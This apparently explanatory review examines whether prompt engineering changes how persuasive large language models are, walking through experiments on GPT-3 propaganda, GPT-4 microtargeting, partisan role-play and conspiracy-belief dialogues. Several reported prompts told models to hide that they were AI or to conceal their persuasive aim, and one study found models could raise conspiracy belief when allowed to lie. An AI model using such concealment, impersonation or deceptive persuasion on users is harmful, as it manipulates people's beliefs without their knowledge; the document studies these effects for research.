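# Does prompt engineering still matter for persuasion by large language models?

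## What persuasion experiments measure, and what a prompt can add

Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer systems that produce text in reply to written instructions, called prompts. Prompts include both what a user types and the hidden system message in which a company or researcher sets the model's role and goal before the user arrives. Prompt engineering means wording these instructions so that the output does its job better.

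*Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), defines persuasion as a deliberate attempt to move a person's attitudes, beliefs or behavior in a chosen direction. Political scientists, psychologists and AI safety researchers have been measuring how well models do this since GPT-3, and all of them have had to write a prompt first. If the prompt's wording produces much of the effect, a published result reflects that wording as well as the model, and it may not carry over to the next model or a different prompt. Many people believe newer models need less help from the prompt, and testing that belief requires being clear about what the experiments measure.

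### The standard experiment

Most studies follow one plan, and the largest of them shows it well. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which the journal *Science* published in December 2025, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. A participant went through these steps:

1. The participant passed a short writing test, agreed to take part and gave some personal details, such as age.
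2. The survey software drew a political issue at random, for example whether police should use live facial recognition in public spaces. The participant rated agreement with three statements about it from 0 to 100 and explained the rating in a text box.
3. The software assigned the participant at random to a persuasive model or to a control group. For the persuasive groups it also drew the model and the prompt at random.
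4. The participant chatted with the model for between two and ten turns. The average persuasive chat lasted seven turns and nine minutes.
5. The participant rated the same statements again.

People in the control group also chatted with a model, but about harmless subjects such as cats, dogs, phones and homework. The experiment needs this group because people's ratings vary when they answer the same question twice, and because spending ten minutes on a survey can shift an answer without any argument. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the treatment. The persuasive effect is then the average final opinion of the group the model tried to persuade minus that of the control group. The opening ratings mainly make this estimate more precise by accounting for where each person started.

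Other teams use different controls, which can lead two studies to report different effects for the same model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, showed their American control group a video unrelated to politics. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations about feminism, used a stricter baseline. Its control participants recorded their own views on feminism, so that the effect of thinking about the subject would not be counted as the AI's.

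A point can also mean different things in different studies. Hackenburg and colleagues count points on a 0 to 100 scale, so a person who moves from 40 to 50 contributes ten. Chen and colleagues recoded answers from a five-step scale, counting any support as one and opposition or indifference as zero. A person who moves from strong to mild opposition therefore adds nothing, while one who moves from mild opposition to mild support goes from zero to one. The percentage points in Chen and colleagues' results measure the share of people who express support, so they aren't directly comparable with the British figures.

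Studies also differ in the form of persuasion. Many, especially the early ones, use a static message, a single text that people read, while others use a conversation. In the British experiments, a 200-word message by the model GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved it by 2.9 points more. But Noels and colleagues list other experiments in which a static text did as well as a chat. A prompt for a conversation has to work across many replies to a person its author never met, whereas a prompt for a static message shapes the argument only once.

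This literature includes two weaker kinds of evidence. Some researchers ask readers to rate how persuasive a text seems. Noels and colleagues class these ratings as a proxy, since a reader can admire an argument without changing their opinion. Nearly all studies take the second opinion rating immediately after the treatment. When Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions again a month after people chatted with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained.

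### A plain prompt beside an engineered one

A plain prompt only asks the model to persuade. An engineered prompt adds a strategy, a role, examples or constraints meant to make it more persuasive. The engineered prompt that matters most in recent work is the information prompt, which directs the model to persuade by supplying facts and evidence. In the British experiments the two compare roughly as follows:

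| | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Move the user toward a given position | The same |
| Role | None | A canvasser who specializes in information |
| Strategy | "Be as persuasive as you can" | Lead with new facts, cite studies and experts, prefer logic to emotion |

The experiment compared it with six other engineered prompts, each based on storytelling, moral values, social norms, debate rhetoric, deep canvassing (drawing out the user's views before arguing) or a free mixture of all the approaches.

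The prompt gain is the persuasive effect under an engineered prompt minus the effect under a plain prompt, with the model held fixed. In symbols, if *E*(*m*, *p*) is the persuasive effect of model *m* under prompt *p*, then the prompt gain of model *m* is

*G*(*m*) = *E*(*m*, engineered) − *E*(*m*, plain).

Both terms in a prompt gain subtract the same control group, so the gain directly compares two groups of people exposed to persuasion. Differences between research teams' control groups therefore don't affect it, although differences in units still do.

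The plain prompt, however, has no standard text. Chen and colleagues took their information prompt from the British study. Their plain prompt asks for concise, unformatted replies that stay on topic. The information prompt omits those requests and tells the model to hide its aim of persuading, an instruction missing from the plain prompt. The prompt gain in that study therefore includes any effects of reply length and concealment along with the effect of strategy. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) kept some of these instructions constant. Every persuasive conversation began with the same hidden instruction to win a signature on a petition without revealing that purpose, and only the strategy changed.

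An engineered prompt can make a model more persuasive in two ways. First, it can help a weak model with task completion, which means writing coherent text that stays on topic and argues for the assigned side. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues use task completion in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* to explain why larger models write more persuasive messages than small ones. Second, a prompt can change how a competent model argues, for instance by raising its information density, the number of fact-checkable claims it makes in a conversation. The first benefit should fade as models improve, since a model that already stays on topic gains nothing from a reminder to do so. There is no such reason to expect the second to fade, because a competent model may still choose a poor line of argument. It will also follow bad advice in a prompt more closely than a weak model would.

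### The models and their dates

Prompt gains belong to particular models, so the order in which the models appeared matters. These are the main ones in the persuasion literature that compares prompts or models:

| Released | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI |
| November 2022 | GPT-3.5, in the first ChatGPT | OpenAI |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic |
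| August 2024 | GPT-4o, version of August 6 (first release in May) | OpenAI |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5; Grok 3 beta | OpenAI; xAI |
| March 2025 | GPT-4o, version of March 27 | OpenAI |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | OpenAI |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic |
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | xAI |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic |
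| November 2025 | Gemini 3 | Google |

GPT-4o has two rows because different versions of a model can share a name. Developers first train a model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and shape its manner. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size but to differ in post-training. In a direct comparison by Hackenburg and colleagues, the March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that took part in the research, that gap is larger than the gain its statistical models predict from using a hundred times more computation in the first stage of training. Careful papers therefore give dated version names, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07" in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026).

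The newest models that Chen and colleagues tested are about a year older than the strongest public models of December 2026, which are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. In "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI found the two models roughly level on its index of general capability.

Some of the lag comes from the time it takes to recruit thousands of people, and some of it is deliberate. *The AI's Poker Face*, from October 2026, used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o partly because so much earlier persuasion research had used GPT-4o. This keeps results comparable but means studying an old model. The second experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) switched to GPT-5 because OpenAI had deprecated GPT-4.5. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o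 and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-4o left ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, though software developers could still reach it. VentureBeat reported in *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* that other versions would stay open to developers but "chatgpt-4o-latest" would close three days later, which means nobody can repeat a study of that variant with a better prompt.

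### Three claims inside "prompts matter less now"

People who say that prompts matter less now may mean that the prompt gain has fallen, so that an engineered prompt, which used to add a lot to a plain request, now adds little. They may mean that the prompt spread has fallen, which is how much the persuasive effect of one model varies across different prompts. Or they may mean that the choice of model now matters more than the choice of prompt. People switch between these claims, but any one of them can be true when the other two are false.

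In an invented example, an older model has a persuasive effect of 4 points with a plain prompt and 7 with an engineered one, while a newer model has 8 with the plain prompt and 8.5 with the engineered one. The prompt gain has dropped from 3 points to half a point, so the claim about the prompt gain is true here. The newer model with a plain prompt also beats the older model with an engineered one, so a campaign choosing between these two options should focus on getting the newer model.

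A small prompt gain means only that one engineered prompt did not beat one plain prompt by much, so the prompt spread could still be large. In the same example, suppose a third prompt, built on storytelling, cuts the newer model's effect to 2 points. The prompt gain is still half a point, but the effects now range from 2 to 8.5 points, and a careless choice of prompt could reduce the newer model's effect by more than the engineered prompt added to the older model's.

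The invented numbers also don't show why the gain shrank. The newer model may already do by default what the engineered prompt is meant to elicit, or 8.5 points may be close to the most that a short chat can move anyone. These explanations lead to different forecasts, and testing another prompt could distinguish them. If different wording took the newer model to 12 points, then 8.5 would not be close to the limit.

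The size of the newer model's lead also depends on the prompt. The lead is 4 points with the plain prompt and 1.5 with the engineered prompt, so a researcher who tested only one prompt would report one of those figures as the difference between the models. The claim that models matter more than prompts can also become true without any change in how much prompts help, because developers release models that differ more from one another.

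A second example, also invented, shows what an average can hide:

| Invented model | Plain prompt | Engineered prompt | Prompt gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 10 | +3 |
| B | 7 | 11 | +4 |
| C | 10 | 3 | −7 |
| Average | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Engineering the prompt changes the effect by at least 3 points for each of the three models, though a reader who saw only the bottom row would conclude that it is useless. It also reorders the models, moving C from the most persuasive under the plain prompt to the least persuasive under the engineered one. Chen and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in real models, where the information prompt seemed to help some and clearly hurt others.

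Both examples contain an interaction, meaning that the prompt gain differs between models. For two models, the interaction is the difference between their gains, *G*(newer) − *G*(older). In the first example it is −2.5 points, and the gains have the same sign but different sizes. In the second example the gains have opposite signs, which is more awkward in practice because no advice about the prompt holds for every model.

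Whether a prompt and a model interact can depend on the unit used to report the gains. If a prompt raises one model's effect from 4 points to 6 and another's from 8 to 12, the gains differ in points (2 and 4) but are both 50 percent, so the same data show an interaction in points and none in percent. Other things equal, estimating an interaction as precisely as a single prompt gain also takes about four times as many participants, because an interaction compares four groups of people instead of two and the random error of all four adds up. A small study that finds no interaction is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

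## 2021 to 2023: GPT-3 and the need for careful prompts

OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next word in text, most of it from the internet. A model trained this way continues whatever text it is given. If asked for a message in favor of vaccination, it may write one, or it may write an anecdote about flu shots, because either could plausibly come next on a web page. Researchers who wanted persuasive text from GPT-3 therefore put more than a request in the prompt, and often sorted through the output afterwards.

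### Examples in the prompt

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, showed that the model could learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, with no retraining. Researchers call this few-shot prompting. A zero-shot prompt gives an instruction but no examples.

Putting examples in the prompt only partly made up for GPT-3's weakness at following instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained GPT-3 further on demonstrations that people had written and on people's rankings of its outputs. Hired reviewers preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt 71% of the time. The tasks were general, such as brainstorming and story writing, so these figures measure how well the models followed instructions, not how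 well they persuaded.

Karinshak, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Working with AI to persuade*, compared zero-shot and few-shot prompts for writing messages urging people to get a COVID-19 vaccine. They ran ten zero-shot prompts three times each. One was just the start of a sentence, "You should get a COVID-19 vaccine because:". They ran a few-shot prompt, which gave an instruction to persuade someone followed by two sample messages, 27 times. Finally, they gave a zero-shot prompt to davinci-instruct-beta, an early version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had built to interpret instructions better. Coders judged whether each message was accurate, was relevant to COVID-19 vaccination and attempted to persuade. A message was usable if it met all three standards without edits.

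| Prompt and model | Messages | Accurate | Relevant | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, GPT-3 | 30 | 73.3% | 40.0% | 4 (13.3%) |
| Few-shot, GPT-3 | 52 | 57.7% | 88.5% | 16 (30.8%) |
| Zero-shot, davinci-instruct-beta | 10 | 40.0% | 80.0% | 2 (20.0%) |

The examples mainly kept GPT-3 on topic. Its training text ended in 2019, before the pandemic, and some zero-shot messages strayed to rubella or flu. But the zero-shot messages scored higher on accuracy, perhaps partly because a message with no factual claims counted as accurate, and many of them were short and casual, with few facts. One few-shot message described an approved nasal-spray vaccine against COVID-19 that did not exist.

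The share of usable messages more than doubled, but the sample was small. By a simple test, a gap this large would appear about 8% of the time even if the two prompts were equally good. The gain in relevance is too large to attribute to chance. The researchers also used different length limits and randomness settings with the two prompts, so the wording wasn't the only thing that changed.

None of these figures measures opinion. Karinshak and colleagues later showed messages to 852 people and then to another 1,496, but each person read either a message from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or one of ten GPT-3 messages that the researchers had picked to represent the model's best work. When the messages had no source labels, readers rated the GPT-3 messages as more effective and their arguments as stronger, and reported more positive attitudes to vaccination. Because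 the GPT-3 messages were hand-picked, these results can't show which prompt would have persuaded more people.

### Editing the prompt and choosing the output

One experiment from the period showed readers the output of two prompts and recorded what they believed afterwards. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, started from six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert, likely state-aligned campaigns from Iran or Russia. For each article, the team wrote a one-sentence thesis, for example that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the US–Mexico border wall. Some theses were false and others debatable.

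The original prompt gave GPT-3 three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects to set the style and structure, and one or two sentences from the real article to set the topic. The team generated three articles per topic, 18 in all, and at this stage discarded output only if it was too short or too long.

In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 American adults. Each respondent first rated their agreement with the theses for four randomly chosen topics without reading an article, which provided the control data. The respondent then read one article on each of the other two topics, written by either GPT-3 or the propagandists, and rated those theses. The main measure was the share who agreed or strongly agreed.

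| What respondents had read | Agreed with the thesis | Points above control |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic (control) | 24.4% | |
| Human-written propaganda | 47.4% | 23.0 |
| GPT-3, original prompt, all articles | 43.5% | 19.1 |
| GPT-3, original prompt, after human screening | 45.6% | 21.2 |
| GPT-3, edited prompt, all articles | 46.4% | 22.0 |
| GPT-3, edited prompt, best article of three | 52.7% | 28.3 |

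The team edited the prompt to simulate the help of a fluent English speaker. The real propaganda contained typos and grammatical errors, so the team corrected the three example articles. They also replaced the excerpt from the real article with their own thesis statement. Agreement was 2.9 points higher with the edited prompt than with the original.

Both prompts were engineered, since each contained three full examples, so the 2.9-point difference isn't a prompt gain in the sense of the previous section. The edit also made two changes at once, one of which gave GPT-3 the sentence that respondents would later rate. Some of the difference may therefore come from articles that matched the survey question more closely, without being more convincing in general. The paper's main text also doesn't test the two prompts against each other. It compares each with the human-written propaganda and finds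 that the original prompt did significantly worse, while the edited one did not. These results don't establish that the edited prompt beat the original.

Screening the articles raised agreement nearly as much as editing did. A person read all 18 articles from the original prompt and removed the two that failed to make the intended claim, which raised average agreement by 2.1 points. To shift the average that much, those two must have drawn agreement about 19 points lower than the articles kept on the same topics, a gap roughly as large as GPT-3's whole average effect. The original prompt did worse largely because of these two articles, while most of the rest did about as well as the real propaganda. A clear thesis statement in the prompt may have helped by preventing such failures.

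The 52.7% in the last row deserves less weight because Goldstein and colleagues used the same survey results to pick the best of the three articles on each topic. Even if all three were equally persuasive, chance would make one look best, so picking the winner afterward inflates the figure. A propagandist without survey data would have to guess which article would do best.

### Plain requests to models trained on instructions

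By late 2022, researchers could use descendants of GPT-3 that OpenAI had further trained to follow instructions. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) tested two of them that November and December in three experiments with 4,829 Americans, reported in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*. They used a plain prompt with no examples or advice on strategy, asking the model to "try your best" to write a message of about 200 or 250 words that could persuade a reader to agree with a stated idea.

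Bai and colleagues used the standard design, measuring support on a scale from 0 to 100 and comparing it with that of a control group that read about something unrelated, such as the history of skiing. Messages from text-davinci-002, a late version of GPT-3, raised support for a public smoking ban by 3.6 points relative to control. Messages from text-davinci-003, which belongs to the GPT-3.5 family, raised support for an assault weapons ban by 1.8 points and for four other policies, including a carbon tax and paid parental leave, by an average of 3.2 points. These effects are much smaller than those in the propaganda experiment, but Goldstein and colleagues measured the share of people who agreed with each thesis. Their theses were also mostly obscure factual claims on which few readers would have had a settled view.

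The first two experiments also tested messages by ordinary people, who were given the same request as the model and were promised a $100 bonus for the most persuasive entry. Their messages moved support by 3.4 and 2.4 points, which did not differ significantly from the effects of the models' messages. A plain prompt was thus enough to match amateurs. Bai and colleagues did not test professional writers or a second prompt.

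Bai and colleagues also tested human selection. For each of the two policies, 300 people each read five of the model's drafts and chose the one they thought most likely to persuade. The chosen drafts outperformed the unselected ones by 1.5 points on smoking and 0.5 on assault weapons, but neither difference was significant. The pooled difference was 0.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 1.9. This was not significant either, though the true gain could still be large enough to matter, since the total effects were only two to four points. The researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no difference" and "some difference". These favored no difference by about 8 to 1 and 23 to 1, but such ratios depend on how large a difference the analyst considers plausible beforehand.

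Screening helped in the propaganda study, while choosing a favorite did little here, because screening was the easier task. Goldstein and colleagues' reader only had to notice when an article failed to make its claim. The people in Bai and colleagues' study had to predict which of several competent arguments would change a stranger's mind, and earlier research that Bai and colleagues cite suggests that laypeople are poor at this. If instruction training had already removed most of the off-target drafts, only the harder task was left.

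A comparison of GPT-3 with its successor loosely fits this account. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) asked GPT-3 and then ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5 in February 2023, to rewrite real British political ads. Each model wrote one version of each ad for people high in openness to experience, a personality trait that includes a taste for novelty, and one for people low in it. A separate language model then predicted how much each version would appeal to people high in openness. On average, the two versions' scores differed by only 0.07 standard deviations when GPT-3 wrote them, compared with 0.51 when ChatGPT did.

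About 800 people then rated ads from each model, drawn from the ten pairs whose versions differed most. People found ChatGPT's ads less persuasive the further the ads were from their own personality. The estimate for GPT-3 was a third as large and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). But ChatGPT's prompt included an extra instruction to make the ad "slightly more persuasive" to the target group without overselling. Model and prompt changed together, so the improvement can't be credited to either alone. The study also measured how persuasive people rated the ads, which is a proxy for opinion change.

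### Were prompts decisive?

The literature often treats prompts as decisive in this period. In their survey, Noels and colleagues call prompt design "a critical lever" for persuasion. Their evidence comes partly from later models and partly from the propaganda experiment, where they cite the 46.4% agreement under the edited prompt as essentially equal to the 47.4% for human propaganda. Their discussion of prompts omits the 43.5% agreement under the original prompt, so a reader could suppose that the model's propaganda was weak until the prompt was edited. The original prompt had already produced 19.1 of the 22.0 percentage points by which the edited prompt raised agreement.

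Prompts may still have mattered a great deal to GPT-3. The propaganda experiment can't show how much the three example articles contributed, because nobody in it read what the model wrote from a bare request. Karinshak and colleagues' coding allows a rough estimate of how much prompts could matter. If irrelevant messages persuade nobody and all relevant ones persuade equally well, raising the share of relevant messages from 40.0% to 88.5% would more than double the average effect. The two failed propaganda articles lend the first assumption some support. But the gap in relevance would probably have been smaller on a familiar subject, because COVID-19 was unusually hard for a model whose training text ended in 2019.

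Only Goldstein and colleagues varied the wording of the prompt for the same task and measured what readers of the output then believed. They compared two few-shot prompts. Karinshak and colleagues compared a zero-shot prompt with a few-shot one, but only on the quality of the text. Bai and colleagues measured readers' opinions but used only one plain prompt. Simchon and colleagues randomly assigned readers to ads written for one of two personality types and collected their ratings.

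There is good evidence that GPT-3 needed careful prompts to produce usable text, but mostly indirect evidence that it needed them to change minds. The need also depended on the kind of model. Within a year of the propaganda survey, Bai and colleagues got persuasive messages from a plain request, using models trained to follow instructions. In November 2023 they gave the smoking-ban request to GPT-4 and found its messages linguistically similar to the earlier ones. They inferred that the effects would likely persist with newer models, but did not test the new messages on readers.

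## 2023 to 2024: elaborate prompts for GPT-4 add little

GPT-4 could write a competent political message from a plain request, so researchers began asking whether a more sophisticated prompt would make the message more persuasive. They tried techniques that campaigns use or that people fear propagandists will use, such as tailoring a message to the reader's personal data or posing as a supporter of the reader's party.

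### Fitting the message to the reader

Political microtargeting uses personal data to send different messages to different people. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested whether this makes messages written by GPT-4 more persuasive. In July 2023, 8,587 Americans reported ten attributes, including age, occupation, religion and party. Software then assigned them at random to four groups. The control group read nothing, and the second group read a generic message. The third read a message tailored to between one and nine of the reader's attributes, and the fourth read one tailored to attributes the reader did not have. GPT-4 wrote a new message of about 200 words for each reader, arguing for one of four positions.

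The persuasive effects, in percentage points, were:

| Issue | Generic | Correct attributes | Wrong attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, the tailored messages did slightly worse than the generic ones, though the difference was not significant (P = 0.226). They did significantly worse on China and NATO, and did not do significantly better on any issue. Each additional attribute given to GPT-4 raised the effect by an estimated 0.13 points, which was also not significant.

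GPT-4 did make some use of the data. On NATO, messages based on correct attributes beat those based on wrong ones by 4.7 points under identical instructions, a statistically significant difference. But correctly targeted messages still did no better than untargeted ones. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments for these positions may be the same for most people, or that GPT-4's picture of what particular groups believe may have been wrong or stereotyped. They add that they tried only one model and one way of prompting it, so a better method might show a benefit.

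Both prompts were engineered. The generic one told GPT-4 that it was a political persuasion expert and should choose its arguments, tone and style strategically and try to pass as human. The tailored prompt added the personal data and instructions for using it discreetly. The experiment therefore measured what personal data added to an already engineered prompt. Nobody read a message from a plain prompt, so we can't tell how much of the 6.20 points came from the model and how much from the expert role.

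### Posing as a party supporter

A second experiment from 2023 had a baseline much closer to a plain prompt. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, studied what they call partisan role-play. Their prompt told GPT-4 to assume "the language and beliefs" of a partisan Democrat or Republican, even when arguing for a position that the party normally opposes. The baseline prompt asked for a persuasive argument of about 187 words, and otherwise only told GPT-4 to hide that it was an AI and to leave out any text besides the argument.

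The 4,955 participants were almost evenly divided between Republicans and Democrats. Everyone outside a control group read messages on three statements: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that US elections are rigged, and that deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration. Some read only arguments for the statements, and others read only arguments against them.

When GPT-4 posed as a supporter of the reader's own party, it moved opinion 1.23 points further than it did without a role in arguing for the statements (P = 0.258), and 1.28 points less in arguing against them (P = 0.244). The second figure is positive in the paper because the paper reports support for the statement, which those messages were meant to lower. Averaged over the two directions, the gain from the role prompt is almost zero.

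Election rigging looked like an exception. When GPT-4 argued that elections are rigged, role-play increased persuasion by 2.55 points, but the effect was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. When GPT-4 argued that elections are not rigged, role-play reduced persuasion by 2.44 points, though this was not significant. In both cases, readers of role-play messages ended up more inclined to believe that elections are rigged than readers of ordinary messages.

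Role-play was sometimes more persuasive when the model pretended to belong to the reader's party rather than a different one. Matched role-play beat mismatched role-play by 4.26 points when the model argued that elections are rigged and by 3.69 points when it argued against vaccine mandates, and both differences remained significant after the correction. The other four combinations of issue and direction showed no significant difference. A campaign can apparently be less persuasive if it poses as the wrong party, but matched role-play did no better overall than no role-play.

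The impersonation was muted. The prompt forbade open references to party, which earlier research had found persuasive, and readers guessed the intended partisanship correctly only 46% of the time. GPT-4 also wrote only three messages for each prompt and position, so the comparison depends partly on which messages it happened to produce. A prompt for more overt impersonation, or a larger number of messages, might have given a different result.

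The experiment also shows that GPT-4 could write at a professional standard without role-play or advice on strategy. Bai and colleagues had found that messages from a plain prompt matched those of amateurs. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues recruited eight professional political consultants, and GPT-4 without a role beat their messages by 3.0 points when arguing for the statements and by 2.4 points when arguing against them. The advantage came from positions associated with the political right, and all the consultants were Democrats. On positions associated with the left, GPT-4 and the consultants did not differ significantly.

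### How small a gain these experiments could detect

A nonsignificant result is weak evidence that elaborate prompts don't help if the experiment could have missed a worthwhile gain. The reported differences and P values allow a rough estimate of each comparison's precision. In the table, the smallest detectable difference is the true difference that would give the experiment an 80% chance of a significant result. All figures are in points, and positive differences favor the more elaborate prompt.

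| Comparison | Difference | Approximate 95% interval | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microtargeted against generic | −1.4 | −3.6 to 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Role-play against none, arguing for | 1.2 | −0.9 to 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Role-play against none, arguing against | −1.3 | −3.4 to 0.9 | 3.1 |

Neither experiment could reliably detect a gain of 2 points, about a third of the 6.2-point effect of the generic messages in the microtargeting experiment, but large gains are hard to reconcile with the intervals. The microtargeting estimate was negative, so a true average gain of much more than 1 point is unlikely, at least for these issues and this prompt. Pooling the two directions of the role-play experiment gives an interval of about −1.5 to 1.5 points, so a gain of 1 point from role-play remains quite possible.

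### Four strategies in two experiments

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, designed their experiments to find smaller differences. They ran two in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on the teaching of political topics in schools with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view, or in an assigned direction if the person was neutral. The researchers asked the same three questions before and after, and compared four treatments with control groups that read or chatted about board games:

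- The generic message came from a prompt that gave GPT-4 the role of an expert in persuasive messages and a series of steps to work through.
- For the microtargeted message, the prompt supplied the person's background and views and told GPT-4 to tailor the message without mentioning them.
- In the direct conversation, GPT-4 argued its case over six turns, using persuasion tactics drawn from earlier research.
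- In the motivational interview, also six turns long, GPT-4 asked questions meant to help people talk themselves into the new position. The prompt forbade it to introduce arguments of its own.

Two theories of persuasion predicted that each treatment would work better than the one listed before it. One theory is that people respond more to arguments fitted to them, and the other is that people change their minds more when they engage actively with an argument. The results did not follow the predicted order. Most effects were between about 2.5 and 4 points, and the first three treatments did about equally well. The motivational interview, which the researchers expected to work best, often had the weakest effect, and on immigration it did not differ significantly from the control.

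Argyle and colleagues planned for enough participants to detect differences of 2 points between treatments. A later calculation put the limit at about 1.5 points, and they acknowledge that they might miss anything smaller. Those differences are small by the standards of the field, but the total effects were small too. If a generic message moves people 3 points, a prompt that adds 1 point makes it a third more persuasive, and this design could easily miss that gain. The experiments are evidence against the large benefits that theorists expected, but they don't rule out a proportional improvement that a campaign would find worthwhile.

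The generic prompt was again elaborate, with an expert role and a list of steps. Both conversational prompts included personal data that the generic prompt lacked, so comparing the generic message with the direct conversation can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the data. The two conversations are easier to compare because they had the same length and used the same data. The one whose prompt allowed arguments generally did better than the one whose prompt ruled them out.

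### Conspiracy beliefs and a short prompt

The best-known persuasion study of the GPT-4 period used a simple prompt. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, explain why they believed it, and rate their belief from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, then discussed the theory with them for three rounds, while a control group chatted with the model about something unrelated. The prompt was a few sentences long and told the model to persuade the person to drop the theory, to work from the person's own reasoning, and to use simple language. It also included the person's rating and explanation.

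The study's numbers have changed since publication. In 2026 *Science* issued an expression of concern about it. According to Phelan's summary in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the article's rules for excluding participants did not match those in the analysis code, and an error in the merging code had added stray rows to the public dataset. On September 29, 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand added corrected data to the study's public record. The corrected samples are 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. Across both experiments, 2,044 people gave complete ratings before and after the dialogue. The original abstract had counted 2,190.

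The correction barely changed the main result: the dialogues still reduced belief by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. This figure is a proportion of the starting belief, so a fall from 80 to 64 would count as 20%, and it can't be compared directly with the points in the political experiments. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments, which is better support than any reanalysis of the original data.

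A strong effect from a short prompt shows that elaborate instructions weren't necessary. It doesn't show which part of the short prompt did the work. The follow-up, *Just the facts*, took this up with 1,297 participants and eight versions of the dialogue with GPT-4. Some versions changed what the participants knew or did, and others changed what the model did:

| Change | Who or what it changed | Reduction in belief |
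|---|---|---|
| Telling people that the AI aimed to change their minds | Participant | Remained |
| Asking people to debate the AI | Participant | Remained |
| Supplying facts without otherwise trying to persuade | Model | Remained |
| Keeping the replies concise | Model | Remained |
| Persuading without any counterevidence | Model | No effect |

GPT-4 changed people's beliefs even without an instruction to persuade, as long as it gave them relevant facts. When the prompt told it to persuade without using counterevidence, the effect disappeared. The researchers also classified the tactics that GPT-4 used and found that only reasoning-based ones accounted for changes in belief. This is consistent with the weak results of Argyle and colleagues' motivational interview, in which GPT-4 also could not present its own arguments.

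"Remained" means that the dialogue still reduced belief, but not necessarily by as much. Eight equal groups would have about 160 people each, which is enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.3 standard deviations. The experiment could therefore detect the loss of the whole effect much more easily than a modest improvement. If people's changes in belief had a standard deviation of 20 points, for example, one version could beat another by 5 points without the experiment detecting it.

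Restrictive prompts can also make later models less persuasive. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model. The model argued for the theory with some participants and against it with others. When the prompts permitted lying, models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Telling the model to give only accurate information greatly weakened its ability to promote conspiracies, because this took away material it would otherwise have used.

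These experiments suggest that GPT-4 had a small prompt gain and a wide prompt spread. Nobody found an elaborate prompt that clearly beat a simple one, but a badly chosen restriction could remove the persuasive effect altogether.

### Changing the wording and changing the information

"Prompt engineering" can mean changing the wording of the instruction, such as telling a model to act as an expert, tell a story or be concise, or giving the model new information, such as the reader's age, party or reasons for a belief. Despite its name, the information prompt is the first kind, because it tells the model to argue with facts without supplying any.

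The benefits of elaborate wording and of personal data may change differently as models improve. A better model can use evidence without being told to, which would make that instruction redundant. But no model, however good, can infer a stranger's religion from a generic request. If personal data helps at all, a better model might make more use of it. A finding that elaborate wording no longer helps would therefore be little evidence about whether personal data helps, and vice versa.

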